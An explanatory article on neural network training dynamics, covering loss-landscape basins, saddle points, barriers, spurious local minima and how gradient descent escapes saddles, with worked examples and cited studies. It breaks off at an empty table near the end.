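# Barrier-crossing and trapping in neural network training: basins, saddle points and learning rate schedules

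## What are basins, saddle points and barriers?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are weights on the connections between its units. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to make the network's outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. Sometimes the error stops falling, and it is unclear whether training has finished, is stuck or is just slow.

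The quantity that training lowers is the loss, an average of the errors. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give the standard form, which in slightly different letters is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(uᵢ, θ), vᵢ).

Here θ stands for all the parameters, h(uᵢ, θ) is the network's output on the i-th of n training inputs, vᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures the error on each example. Once the network's design and the data are fixed, L depends only on θ, and this function is the loss landscape. It has one horizontal direction for every parameter, and its height is the loss. Even the small networks trained to read handwritten digits in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) have tens of thousands of parameters, so their full landscapes can't be drawn. A landscape with two parameters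 shows most of the features that matter, but it has fewer ways around an obstacle than one with more dimensions.

### Moving downhill

The gradient ∇L is the list of the slopes of the loss in each parameter direction, and it points steeply uphill. Gradient descent takes a step the opposite way, over and over:

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ).

The number η is the learning rate. According to *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016), progress is very slow if η is too small, and the loss fluctuates around a minimum or even diverges if η is too large. Practitioners therefore often vary η during a run by a fixed rule, called a learning rate schedule.

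Computing the exact gradient requires processing every training example at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a minibatch, a random sample of examples whose number is the batch size B. The estimate is correct on average, but each one has a random error. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, compare this randomness to heat, with an effective temperature roughly proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate. Raising the learning rate or using smaller batches therefore makes training noisier.

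Gradient flow is the opposite extreme, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small and the path becomes a smooth curve with dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). By the chain rule, the loss along this curve changes at the rate −|∇L|², which is never positive, so gradient flow cannot climb. Training can therefore cross a hill only because of the randomness of minibatches or the finite size of the steps.

### A landscape with two minima

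Take two parameters x and y and the loss

f(x, y) = (x² − 1)²/4 + 0.1x + y²/2.

The first term makes two dips, near x = −1 and x = 1. The second tilts the surface so that the left dip is lower, and the third makes a trough around y = 0. The slopes are x³ − x + 0.1 in the x direction and y in the y direction. A critical point is a point where every slope is zero, and f has three of them, all with y = 0.

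Curvature distinguishes them. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along its principal directions. The mixed second derivative of f is zero, so the eigenvalues are 3x² − 1 and 1.

| Critical point | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≈ −1.05 | −0.10 | 2.29 and 1 | global minimum |
| x ≈ 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.97 and 1 | saddle point |
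| x ≈ 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.68 and 1 | spurious local minimum |

The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, so the good minimum, at 2.29, is a little sharper than the poor one, at 1.68. A local minimum is spurious when its loss lies above that of the global minimum, as at x ≈ 0.95. (The negative loss on the left has no significance, since only differences in height affect the motion.)

Gradient descent with η = 0.1 reaches different minima from two starting points that differ by only 0.2 in x. From (0.2, 1), the first step leads to (0.209, 0.9), because the slope in x is slightly negative there. After 50 steps, x is 0.94 and y is almost zero, which puts the run at the poor minimum, with a loss of 0.10. From (0, 1), the first step leads to (−0.01, 0.9), and after 50 steps x is −1.05 and the loss is −0.10.

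The vertical line x ≈ 0.101 separates the two minima. The slope in x is zero on that line, so gradient flow never crosses it. Gradient flow ends at the poor minimum from any point to the right of the line, and at the good one from any point to the left. A minimum's basin is the set of starting points from which gradient flow ends at that minimum, so these two regions are the basins. Gradient flow that starts exactly on the line converges to the saddle, but the line has no area, so a random start has zero probability of landing on it.

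Many papers use "basin" more loosely. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for a region of parameter space within which a model performs nearly identically and outside which it rapidly loses its abilities. This definition describes how far a trained model's parameters can be moved before it loses its abilities, but it does not determine where further training would take them. The strict definition also needs some care when minima are not isolated. Huang and Deng describe the good solutions of very large networks as connected valleys, and it is then sensible to count a whole valley as one minimum.

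### Saddle points with and without an obvious way down

A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum, so the loss rises in some directions from it and falls in others. At the saddle of f, the eigenvalue in the x direction is −0.97, so a small move left or right lowers the loss. A saddle is strict if it has at least one negative eigenvalue. Otherwise it is degenerate, and the directions that lower the loss show up only in third or higher derivatives. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025) call degenerate saddles "non-strict" in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*.

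Every network with several layers multiplies weights together, and these products produce both strict and non-strict saddles. The smallest two-layer network has one weight a followed by one weight b. If its task is to return its input unchanged, its loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0, both slopes are zero and the Hessian eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. Achour and colleagues give a three-layer example with loss ½(xyz − 1)². Its entire Hessian is zero at the origin, so the saddle is not strict. Setting x = y = z = 0.1 lowers the loss by only about 0.001, whereas setting a = b = 0.1 in the two-layer network lowers it by about 0.01. Closer to the saddle, the three-layer decrease is an even smaller fraction of the two-layer one.

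A critical point whose Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and no negative ones may be a minimum or a degenerate saddle, and the Hessian alone does not determine which. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015) therefore restricts its guarantees to functions without such points.

### Energy barriers and linear barriers

Any path from the poor minimum of f to the good one must cross the line x ≈ 0.101. On that line the loss is 0.255 + y²/2, so it is lowest at y = 0, which is the saddle point. The energy barrier is the rise in loss from a minimum to the lowest pass that leads out of its basin. It is about 0.16 from the poor minimum and about 0.36 from the good one.

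In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) define the barrier between two trained networks using the path whose highest point is lowest among all possible paths between them. With two parameters, a line and a formula are enough to find that path, as above. With a million parameters, nobody can check every path, so researchers often measure something much easier to compute, the loss along the straight line between the two networks. They get the points on this line by averaging the networks' weights in varying proportions.

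The largest excess on that line is the linear barrier, though papers measure the excess against slightly different baselines. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) subtracts the linear interpolation of the two endpoint losses at each position, while *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) subtracts their average and assumes that the endpoints have about the same loss. For f the first convention gives 0.25 and the second 0.26. A run in the poor basin has to climb only 0.16, even though the straight line here passes exactly over the saddle. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) follows an older usage, in which a barrier is any rise in loss on the line from a network's untrained state to its trained state.

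A low linear barrier shows that the energy barrier is low, because the straight line is one of the available paths, but the energy barrier can be low even when the linear barrier is high. The two-weight network is an example. Its loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero wherever ab = 1, so (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are both solutions, and they compute the same function. Halfway between them, at (5.05, 5.05), the product is 25.5 and the loss is about 300, which is the linear barrier. The energy barrier is zero, because the curve ab = 1 connects the two solutions and the loss is zero all along it.

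Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* that this is not limited to tiny networks. Where multiplying one layer's weights by a constant can be undone by rescaling the next layer, two solutions in the same connected zero-loss set can have an arbitrarily high linear barrier between them. The construction needs very large weights, and limiting the size of the weights also limits the barrier between solutions that differ only by such a rescaling. The example has energy barriers too. Both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are solutions, but any path between them must pass through ab = 0, where the loss is ½.

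Yu and Morozov draw an intermediate case, a surface with two minima and two bumps between them. The straight line between the minima runs over a bump and peaks at 1.10, while curved paths through the gap between the bumps peak at about 0.65. There is still a barrier, but it is lower than the peak on the straight line.

Practical networks often behave like the curved examples. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights with different data orders. For all but the smallest network, the error on the line between the two rose to the level of random guessing. They still expected curved low-loss paths between such pairs, and earlier work supported this. Draxler and colleagues had built such paths by placing a chain of intermediate networks between two solutions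 and moving each one downhill at right angles to the chain. For one network of about a million parameters, trained to sort small colour pictures into ten classes, the average training loss was 0.0008 at the solutions and 0.0046 at the highest point of the paths, against 2.3 for an untrained network. Every such path gives an upper limit on the energy barrier, so the true barrier may be lower. In Draxler and colleagues' smallest networks, the loss rose noticeably along the paths, from 0.54 to 0.64 in one case.

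Training will not necessarily follow a path just because the loss does not rise along it. Di Carlo and colleagues found that the curvature rises in the middle of these low-loss paths even where the loss does not, and that noisy training started partway along drifts back towards the ends. They call this obstacle an entropic barrier. It exists only for training with noise, whereas an energy barrier is a property of the loss surface alone.

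### Four meanings of "stuck"

When a loss curve goes flat, people say the run is stuck. "Stuck" can mean at least four things, and a fix for one can be useless or harmful for another.

A run may get trapped in a basin. From (0.2, 1), small steps bring gradient descent to a loss of 0.10, and a million more will leave it there, because the gradient is zero and every curvature is positive. To escape, the run needs a new starting point, or steps that are random or large enough to get past the 0.16 rise in loss. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, plot an SGD run on a surface with three basins. The run starts in the middle basin, falls into a poor one on the side away from the global minimum, and spends most of its time there before it reaches the global minimum.

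Or the run may be passing slowly by a saddle. Suppose a run on f starts at (0.102, 1), just to the right of the dividing line. The loss drops quickly to about 0.26 as y shrinks, is still 0.25 after 50 steps, and reaches 0.10 by step 100. For the first half of the run x barely moves, because the slope near a saddle is tiny. The gradient is small here too, but one eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative, so the run will escape if left alone, and sooner with a small random nudge. A higher learning rate also speeds up the escape, since the distance from the saddle grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.97η per step.

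The third possibility is a drift across a flat region, where the slope is small and the curvature is close to zero in many directions. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found that networks' weights kept moving long distances after the loss seemed to have converged. In a flat region, each step lowers the loss by roughly η|∇L|², so with a slope of 0.01 and η = 0.1 it takes 100,000 steps to lower the loss by 1. If the loss on the plateau is high, the remedy is larger steps or a longer run. If the plateau is at the minimum, like the curve ab = 1, the weights are moving among equally good solutions and nothing needs fixing. Huang and Deng report a view, based partly on idealised models, that flat and weakly unstable directions hamper training more than bad minima do.

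Finally, the steps may be too large for the valley. If gradient descent on f starts from (−1, 0) with η = 1, x soon alternates between −1.19 and −0.80, on either side of the good minimum, and never reaches it. The sharpness there is 2.29, so the classical condition in *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) limits η to 2/2.29 ≈ 0.87. The gradient stays well away from zero, alternating between about −0.39 and +0.39. Lowering the learning rate fixes this within a few dozen steps, but it would slow a run on a plateau and make escape from a poor basin less likely. A run can also bounce without stalling. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), the loss of real networks jumps up and down over short stretches but keeps falling over long ones.

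## Do neural networks have bad local minima, and do training runs end in them?

Almost every network with nonlinear units has spurious local minima, and gradient descent on small networks often ends in one. This happens far less often when a network has a few more units than its task requires. There is less evidence about the large networks in use today, because their loss landscapes are too big to search.

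### How expectations changed

Small networks trained in the late 1980s and early 1990s converged unreliably. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) describes how this unreliability led many people to turn to methods with convex losses, where every local minimum is global. Researchers later noticed that repeated training runs of larger networks gave very similar results on new data. This would be surprising if training could get trapped in many local minima with very different losses.

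Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points are the main obstacle in high dimensions and that local minima matter much less. A critical point is a minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the loss were equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others, a critical point in ten dimensions would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a minimum. In 100 dimensions the chance would be about 1 in 10³⁰.

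Curvatures in different directions are not independent, so Dauphin and colleagues relied on a 2007 calculation by Alan Bray and David Dean for random Gaussian functions, which are smooth random surfaces whose heights follow a normal distribution. It shows how the Hessian's eigenvalues at a critical point depend on the point's height. Near the global minimum, all the eigenvalues are positive. Higher up, the whole distribution shifts toward negative values, so more eigenvalues are negative and some lie near zero. Exceptions become exponentially rare as the number of dimensions grows. A critical point with a high loss is therefore almost certainly a saddle, and a local minimum almost certainly has a loss close to the lowest possible. The eigenvalues near zero produce plateaus around the saddles, where a slow run can appear to have reached a minimum.

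The loss of a neural network is not a random Gaussian function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output), using downsized images of digits and objects. They located critical points with Newton's method, which converges to saddles as well as minima. The fraction of negative eigenvalues rose with the loss, as the theory predicts. The eigenvalues did not follow the predicted distribution exactly, and a large share were zero. This is decent evidence for the trend in small networks, though it covers only the critical points that Newton's method reached.

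Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive a similar picture from the structure of a network. Their network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input value times the product of the weights along it if every unit on the path is active. They made parts of this sum random, which turned the loss into the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet whose critical points mathematicians had already counted.

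This step relies on strong assumptions. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 7.84 million paths, and the 10,000 paths that start at the same input all share its value. The spin-glass model instead gives every path its own independent random value. It also requires that all paths are active with the same probability, that a small set of distinct weights spread evenly over the network can replace the full set of weights, and that the sum of the squared weights stays constant.

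Under these assumptions, the lowest critical points lie in a band just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima above that band shrinks exponentially as the network grows. Small networks still have a real chance of ending in a poor minimum, so the result fits both the early failures and the later successes. Choromanska and colleagues said some of the assumptions may be unrealistic. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues redid the calculation without the restriction to ReLUs and reported both strengths and weaknesses in the spin-glass approach. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped trying to derive explicit links between neural networks and spin glasses, and uses spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient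 descent.

### What the theorems establish

Proofs about actual networks are less reassuring, and the favorable ones concern linear networks, whose units add up their weighted inputs. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that some linear networks with one hidden layer have no spurious minima, and Kenji Kawaguchi extended this to deep linear networks with squared error in 2016. Every critical point of the loss in these networks is either a global minimum or a saddle. The smallest example is the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², whose only critical points are the global minima on the curve ab = 1 and the saddle at the origin.

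But a linear network computes only linear functions, however many layers it has. *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves that the guarantee fails with even a slight nonlinearity. The theorem covers networks with one output and one hidden layer of at least two ReLU-like units, trained on squared error. If the training inputs are all different and no linear function fits the data exactly, there is a spurious local minimum with the same loss as the best linear fit. Most real datasets meet these conditions.

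For example, suppose the data are the three points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The best straight line is y = 2/3, with a total squared error of 2/3. Two ReLUs can fit all three points exactly, since max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|. But suppose both units have an input weight of 0 and a bias (a constant added to the unit's input) of 1, and their output weights are 2/3 and 0. The network then outputs 2/3 everywhere. Both units are active at all three points and stay active after any small change to the weights, so the outputs at these points still lie on a straight line. No straight line has an error below 2/3, so the network is at a spurious local minimum.

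It is possible to leave this minimum without raising the loss, however. Because the second unit's output weight is zero, its input weight can change to 1 and its bias to 0 without affecting the loss. The unit then computes max(0, x), and raising its output weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent started at the minimum would still stay there, since the gradient there is zero. Yun and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with at least as many hidden units as training examples have no enclosed valleys, though they still have flat spurious minima.

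*On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) extended the result to any depth, nearly any differentiable loss, and all continuous, non-polynomial activation functions (the functions that turn a unit's input into its output) with a straight segment. The target must not be linear, and each hidden layer needs at least two units. If the activation function has a flat segment, as ReLU does, the spurious minima include a set with at most one dimension fewer than the whole parameter space. In these networks, an entire layer is inactive on every training input, so the output is constant and only the later layers can still adjust it. Random starting weights are very unlikely to switch off every unit in a wide layer, so this set can trap few runs despite its size.

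### How often small networks get trapped

Theorems proving that bad local minima exist don't establish how often training ends in them. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured this in a setting where a perfect solution always exists. A fixed "teacher" network with k ReLU units produces the target outputs, and a "student" network with n units trains to reproduce them. Each network's output is the sum of its units' outputs, so the student adjusts only its input weights. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the loss averaged over that distribution has an exact formula, so training involves no minibatch noise.

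For each pair of sizes with n from k up to 20, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times from random starting weights with a learning rate of 0.1, and stopped each run when the gradient was nearly zero. Because a tiny gradient does not prove that a minimum is nearby, they also bounded the gradient, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue and the third derivatives, using software that guarantees its numerical accuracy. If the gradient is tiny, every curvature is clearly positive and none can change quickly, then the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the stopping point than at the point itself, so a local minimum must lie inside the sphere. In every verified case, that minimum was within two millionths of the stopping point.

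| Teacher units | Runs trapped, equal student | Runs trapped, one extra unit | Runs trapped, two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

With 20 units on each side, 94% of runs failed to reach the global minimum. They ended in local minima, where the curvature is positive in every direction. When the two sides were the same size, the average loss at these minima was between 0.02 and 0.033, although zero was attainable. With fewer than six units, gradient descent always seemed to find the global minimum.

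Traps became more common as the networks grew, but the task grew too, so these results don't necessarily contradict the spin-glass prediction. Spare capacity relative to the task helped, and one or two extra units made a large difference. The last column shows no failures in 1,000 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The steep rise in the column before it also suggests that larger teachers may need more than two spare units.

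All three failed runs with six units reached essentially the same minimum. In it, one student unit points largely away from the teacher unit it should match, and the other five tilt slightly to compensate.

### What extra width changes

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that this pattern groups the minima into families according to how many student units point the wrong way. The properly aligned units adjust to cancel the error of the reversed ones so exactly that the gradient on each reversed unit is zero. The final losses of the runs therefore cluster at a few discrete levels.

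With a teacher of 17 units and gradient flow from 10,000 random starts, the student reached the global minimum in 13.09% of runs when it had 17 units, 59.29% when it had 18 and 99.63% when it had 19. With 17 student units, 27.52% of runs ended with exactly one reversed unit, and with 18 none did. Families of minima with two or more reversed units remained, including some minima that exist only in the wider network. The gain from extra units depends on the details of training, because in a separate comparison of optimisers in the same paper, ordinary gradient descent succeeded in only 77.5% of runs with 19 units.

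*Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Huang, 2026) also examined the loss between these minima using chains of intermediate networks, much as Draxler and colleagues did for image classifiers. At equal width, the chains crossed visible barriers. With one extra unit, they tended to slide into the basin of the global minimum.

Neuron splitting shows how an extra hidden unit can create a direction in which the loss decreases. The operation starts with a narrow network at a critical point, copies one of its hidden units along with the input weights, and divides the unit's output weight v between the copies as λv and (1 − λ)v. The wider network computes the same function for every λ and its gradient is still zero, so the single critical point becomes a line of critical points. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the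 Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out which points on such a plateau are minima when the activation function is smooth.

Suppose the narrow network was at a local minimum with a loss above zero. The wider network has a new option, which is to pull the two copies apart. Move the first copy's input weights by a small vector δ and the second copy's by −λδ/(1 − λ), so that the first-order effects cancel. The loss then changes by approximately

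½ · λ/(1 − λ) · δᵀHδ.

H is the "inner Hessian" of the copied unit, the part of the loss's curvature that comes from the second derivative of that unit's activation function. If H has both positive and negative eigenvalues, then for every λ some δ lowers the loss, so the whole line consists of saddles. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are still minima, but the points outside that range are saddles because the factor λ/(1 − λ) is negative there. If all the eigenvalues are negative, the points outside the range are minima and the points inside it are saddles. Splitting a unit at a saddle never produces a minimum.

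A wider network contains the critical points of narrower ones, often with a downhill direction that the narrower network lacked. It can also have minima that don't come from splitting, such as the surviving families that Huang and colleagues found.

Width also lowers the loss at local minima. Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling (2018), in *Effect of Depth and Width on Local Minima in Deep Learning*, derived a formula for the squared-error loss at any local minimum where the loss is differentiable. The loss equals that of a network that always outputs zero, minus a nonnegative term for each hidden unit. They estimate the size of this reduction for one hidden layer with a fixed pattern of active units, trained on pure noise. With p inputs, d hidden units and m training examples, the remaining loss is about 1 − pd/m of the zero-output loss when m is much larger than pd, and zero when pd is well above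 m. Because the data are noise, the estimate describes a network's capacity to fit its training set, not how well it does on new examples.

### Channels that look like flat minima

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) studied the plateaus that neuron splitting creates. In networks of one to five hidden units without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended on a stretch of plateau that is a true minimum. Adding biases removed nearly all of these stretches. But next to the plateaus they found long channels that can look like minima, along which the loss keeps falling extremely slowly and never reaches a bottom.

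In a channel the input weights of two units draw together while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Say the two input weight vectors are w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1, and the output weights are a/2ε and −a/2ε. The pair then contributes

a · [σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)] / 2ε,

where σ is the activation function and x the input. As ε shrinks, this approaches a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x), a linear function of the input multiplied by a factor that acts as a gate. The two units together can only approximate this function, and the approximation improves as ε shrinks. Halving ε doubles the output weights, so the run heads for infinity in pursuit of ever smaller improvements.

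Martinelli and colleagues found channels on every dataset they tried, starting from ordinary random weights, and found them more often when the target function was rough. The final losses were about as good as those at ordinary minima, so a run in a channel has not necessarily failed. But anyone who counts minima by looking for runs that have stopped improving will also count channels as minima. A channel can be recognized by two nearly identical units with large output weights of opposite sign.

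### A hard problem without bad minima

A network without bad local minima can still be hard to train. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree multiplies the signals from its branches in all combinations and sums the products with trainable weights. A tree without branches is a deep linear network, but branching lets it compute logical formulas, including parity.

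The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The parity of 0110 is 0 and that of 0111 is 1. Flipping any one bit flips the parity, so knowing three of four bits doesn't help someone guess it. A tree computes the parity of four bits in two stages, first finding the parity of each pair of bits and then the parity of those two results. This takes three nodes, each with a 2 × 2 × 2 table of weights.

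A theorem of Michael Kearns implies that gradient descent, like any method based on average gradients, cannot learn the parity of every unknown subset of n bits in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with n. This applies to both ReLU networks and tree tensor networks. Furman and colleagues proved that in the tree networks every minimum-norm local minimum is global, so spurious minima of that kind cannot explain the difficulty there. A point is minimum-norm if no other setting of the weights computes the same function with a smaller sum of squares. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) is minimum-norm and (10, 0.1) is not.

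The condition is less restrictive than it sounds, since gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm point passes only through such points. Weight decay also pushes a network towards them, although it can create minima of its own. From any non-optimal point that is not minimum-norm, a path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. Furman and colleagues checked their two main theorems with the proof assistant Lean. The theorems assume squared error averaged over all inputs and a tree that can represent the target exactly, and spurious minima can reappear without these assumptions.

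The difficulty can come from degenerate saddles instead. When every weight in the parity tree is ½, both outputs, one for "even" and one for "odd", are ½ for every string, and the network is at a critical point. To improve, the network's output has to depend on all n bits at once, so the n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree and the node at the top must all change together. If each node changes by an amount s, the improvement contains at least n/2 + 1 factors of s. Furman and colleagues prove that near this point the loss can fall by at most a constant times the distance from the point raised to the power n/2 + 1, which makes it a saddle of order at least n/2.

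For four bits the power is 3, as in the three-weight network with loss ½(xyz − 1)². For 32 bits it is 17, and a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁷. Gradient descent can take an extremely long time to leave a saddle this flat. Such saddles may explain Kearns's result, but this is still a conjecture, because his theorem concerns the whole class of parity functions and the calculation covers only one saddle for one of them.

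### Three failed language models

Outside small, idealised problems it is much harder to say why a run failed. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained the same language model eight times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The model has the 12-layer design of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Each run made one pass through a collection of web text in 272,687 steps. The learning rate warmed up briefly, then decayed gradually to a tenth of its peak.

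Five runs ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the three failed runs ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. The good runs had losses between 2.94 and 2.98, and the failed runs had losses of about 3.07, 3.19 and 3.68. The failed models also scored lower on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The activity in their early layers was much less varied, at 30 to 46 on Oskin's measure, compared with 98 to 107 for the good runs.

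A spurious local minimum could explain these numbers, but so could a degenerate saddle, a plateau too wide to cross in the steps available, or an unstable early phase from which the model had no time to recover. Oskin set out to study the internal workings of trained models, and the paper does not establish why the three runs failed. Finding out would require the gradient size and the smallest Hessian eigenvalues at the end of each failed run, and a test of whether longer training lowers the loss. The starting weights and the data order both differed between runs, so it is also unclear which of them led some runs to fail.

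## How does gradient descent get away from a saddle point, and how long does it take?

Near a strict saddle, gradient descent's distance from the saddle grows exponentially, so it usually leaves quickly unless it starts extremely close. Escape can take far longer when a run passes near many saddles in a row, or when a saddle has no negative curvature. Minibatch noise usually helps the run escape, but at some saddles it pushes the run back toward the saddle.

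### Leaving one strict saddle

Close to a critical point the loss is roughly quadratic. In a principal direction with curvature λ, the slope at distance x from the critical point is λx, so one step of gradient descent changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. Where the curvature is positive, x shrinks, provided the steps are not too large. Where the curvature is −γ, x grows by the factor 1 + ηγ at every step. A run that starts at distance δ therefore reaches distance 1 after

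t = ln(1/δ) / ln(1 + ηγ) ≈ ln(1/δ) / (ηγ)

steps. For γ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the growth factor is 1.001 and t is about 13,800. Starting a million times closer, at 10⁻¹², only doubles the time. From exactly zero the run never leaves, because multiplying zero by 1.001 gives zero.

The loss falls by γx²/2, which is only 0.005 at distance 1. Of that fall, 99% happens in the last 2,300 steps, so for the first 11,500 steps the run looks as though it has converged.

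### Random starting points

In the landscape with two minima, a random start has zero probability of landing exactly on the ridge that leads to the saddle. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved more generally that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle. The theorem requires a twice continuously differentiable loss, a starting distribution with a density, and a learning rate below 1/L, where L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change.

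The points near a strict saddle from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface that has no volume, because at least one direction leads away from the saddle and the surface therefore has fewer dimensions than the whole space. To cover distant starting points, Lee and colleagues traced gradient descent backwards from this surface. When η is below 1/L, two different points can't land on the same spot after one step, so every step has a unique inverse. The inverse steps turn a set without volume into other sets without volume, and even infinitely many of these, one for each number of steps, have no volume in total.

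The original theorem covers only a countable number of saddles. Saddles in neural networks often form continuous lines, for example through neuron splitting, and *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the theorem to these. The requirement that the learning rate η be below 1/L is a bigger restriction. At the edge of stability the sharpness is about 2/η, and L is at least as large as the sharpness, so η is about twice the limit or more. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, and ReLUs put kinks in it. It therefore doesn't cover training at the edge of stability or with ReLUs, but that is no evidence that such runs end at saddles.

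Nor does it limit the time. A run that leaves a saddle after a trillion steps satisfies it.

### A chain of saddles

While a run is escaping one saddle, it can also be moving closer to the ridge of the next. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a loss in which this happens repeatedly.

In a simplified version, the loss near the first saddle is −γx₁² + Lx₂², where L now stands for the steepness of the valley walls. Each step multiplies x₁ by 1 + 2ηγ and x₂ by 1 − 2ηL, so x₁ grows while x₂ shrinks. Once x₁ is large enough, the run comes near a second saddle, where x₂ is the downhill direction. By then x₂ is tiny and has to grow back.

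Take η = 0.1, γ = 1 and L = 2, with x₁ = 0.01 and every other coordinate at 0.5. x₁ takes 26 steps to reach 1. Meanwhile, x₂ shrinks to less than a millionth, and it then takes another 77 steps to reach 1. If x₃ is the downhill direction at a third saddle, it has been shrinking for 103 steps by then and takes another 293 to reach 1. Du and colleagues show that the escape time grows by a factor of at least (L + γ)/γ per saddle, which is 3 here.

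The full construction has d saddles in d dimensions. Du and colleagues joined the quadratic pieces with smooth polynomials and reflected the result in every axis, which puts the saddles inside the domain and creates 2ᵈ equivalent minima. With their constants, gradient descent needs at least about 136,000 steps in 10 dimensions and 69 billion in 20. The loss is not pathological in the usual sense, since its smoothness constants grow only polynomially with d. The starting point is uniformly random in a cube.

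All the minima in this example lie outside the starting cube. Du and colleagues expected a similar construction to work with minima inside it, but left this open. They also noted that gradient descent provably avoids such delays on some structured problems, such as finding a matrix square root. The theorem therefore shows that such delays are possible, but not that neural networks contain long chains of this kind. In *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, Zuo (2020) found an exponential escape time with only two parameters, so the slowdown does not require many dimensions.

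### What added noise changes

A small random push near each saddle gives the next downhill coordinate a fresh displacement, however far that coordinate has shrunk, so each escape takes about the same time. In simulations with 5 and 10 dimensions, Du and colleagues saw plateaus lengthen by a fixed factor from saddle to saddle under plain gradient descent, but stay about equally long with random pushes.

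*Escaping From Saddle Points* gives an early guarantee of this kind for SGD with an extra random vector added to the gradient at every step. The loss must satisfy a robust strict-saddle condition, which requires every point to have a gradient of at least some fixed size, clearly negative curvature in some direction, or a nearby local minimum in a bowl-shaped region. The gradient noise must also be bounded. With a small learning rate η, the run comes within roughly √η of a local minimum in about 1/η² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The hidden constant grows polynomially with the number of parameters d, with a power of at least four.

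In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) removed almost all of this dependence on d. Their method, perturbed gradient descent, takes ordinary steps until the gradient is small, then moves the parameters to a random point in a small ball around their current position and continues with ordinary steps. It makes no further random move for a set number of steps, and it stops if the loss has not fallen enough by then.

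The goal is to reach a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and no direction has curvature below −√(ρε). The constant ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes, ℓ limits how fast the gradient changes, and Δ is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss.

| Method | What it guarantees | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
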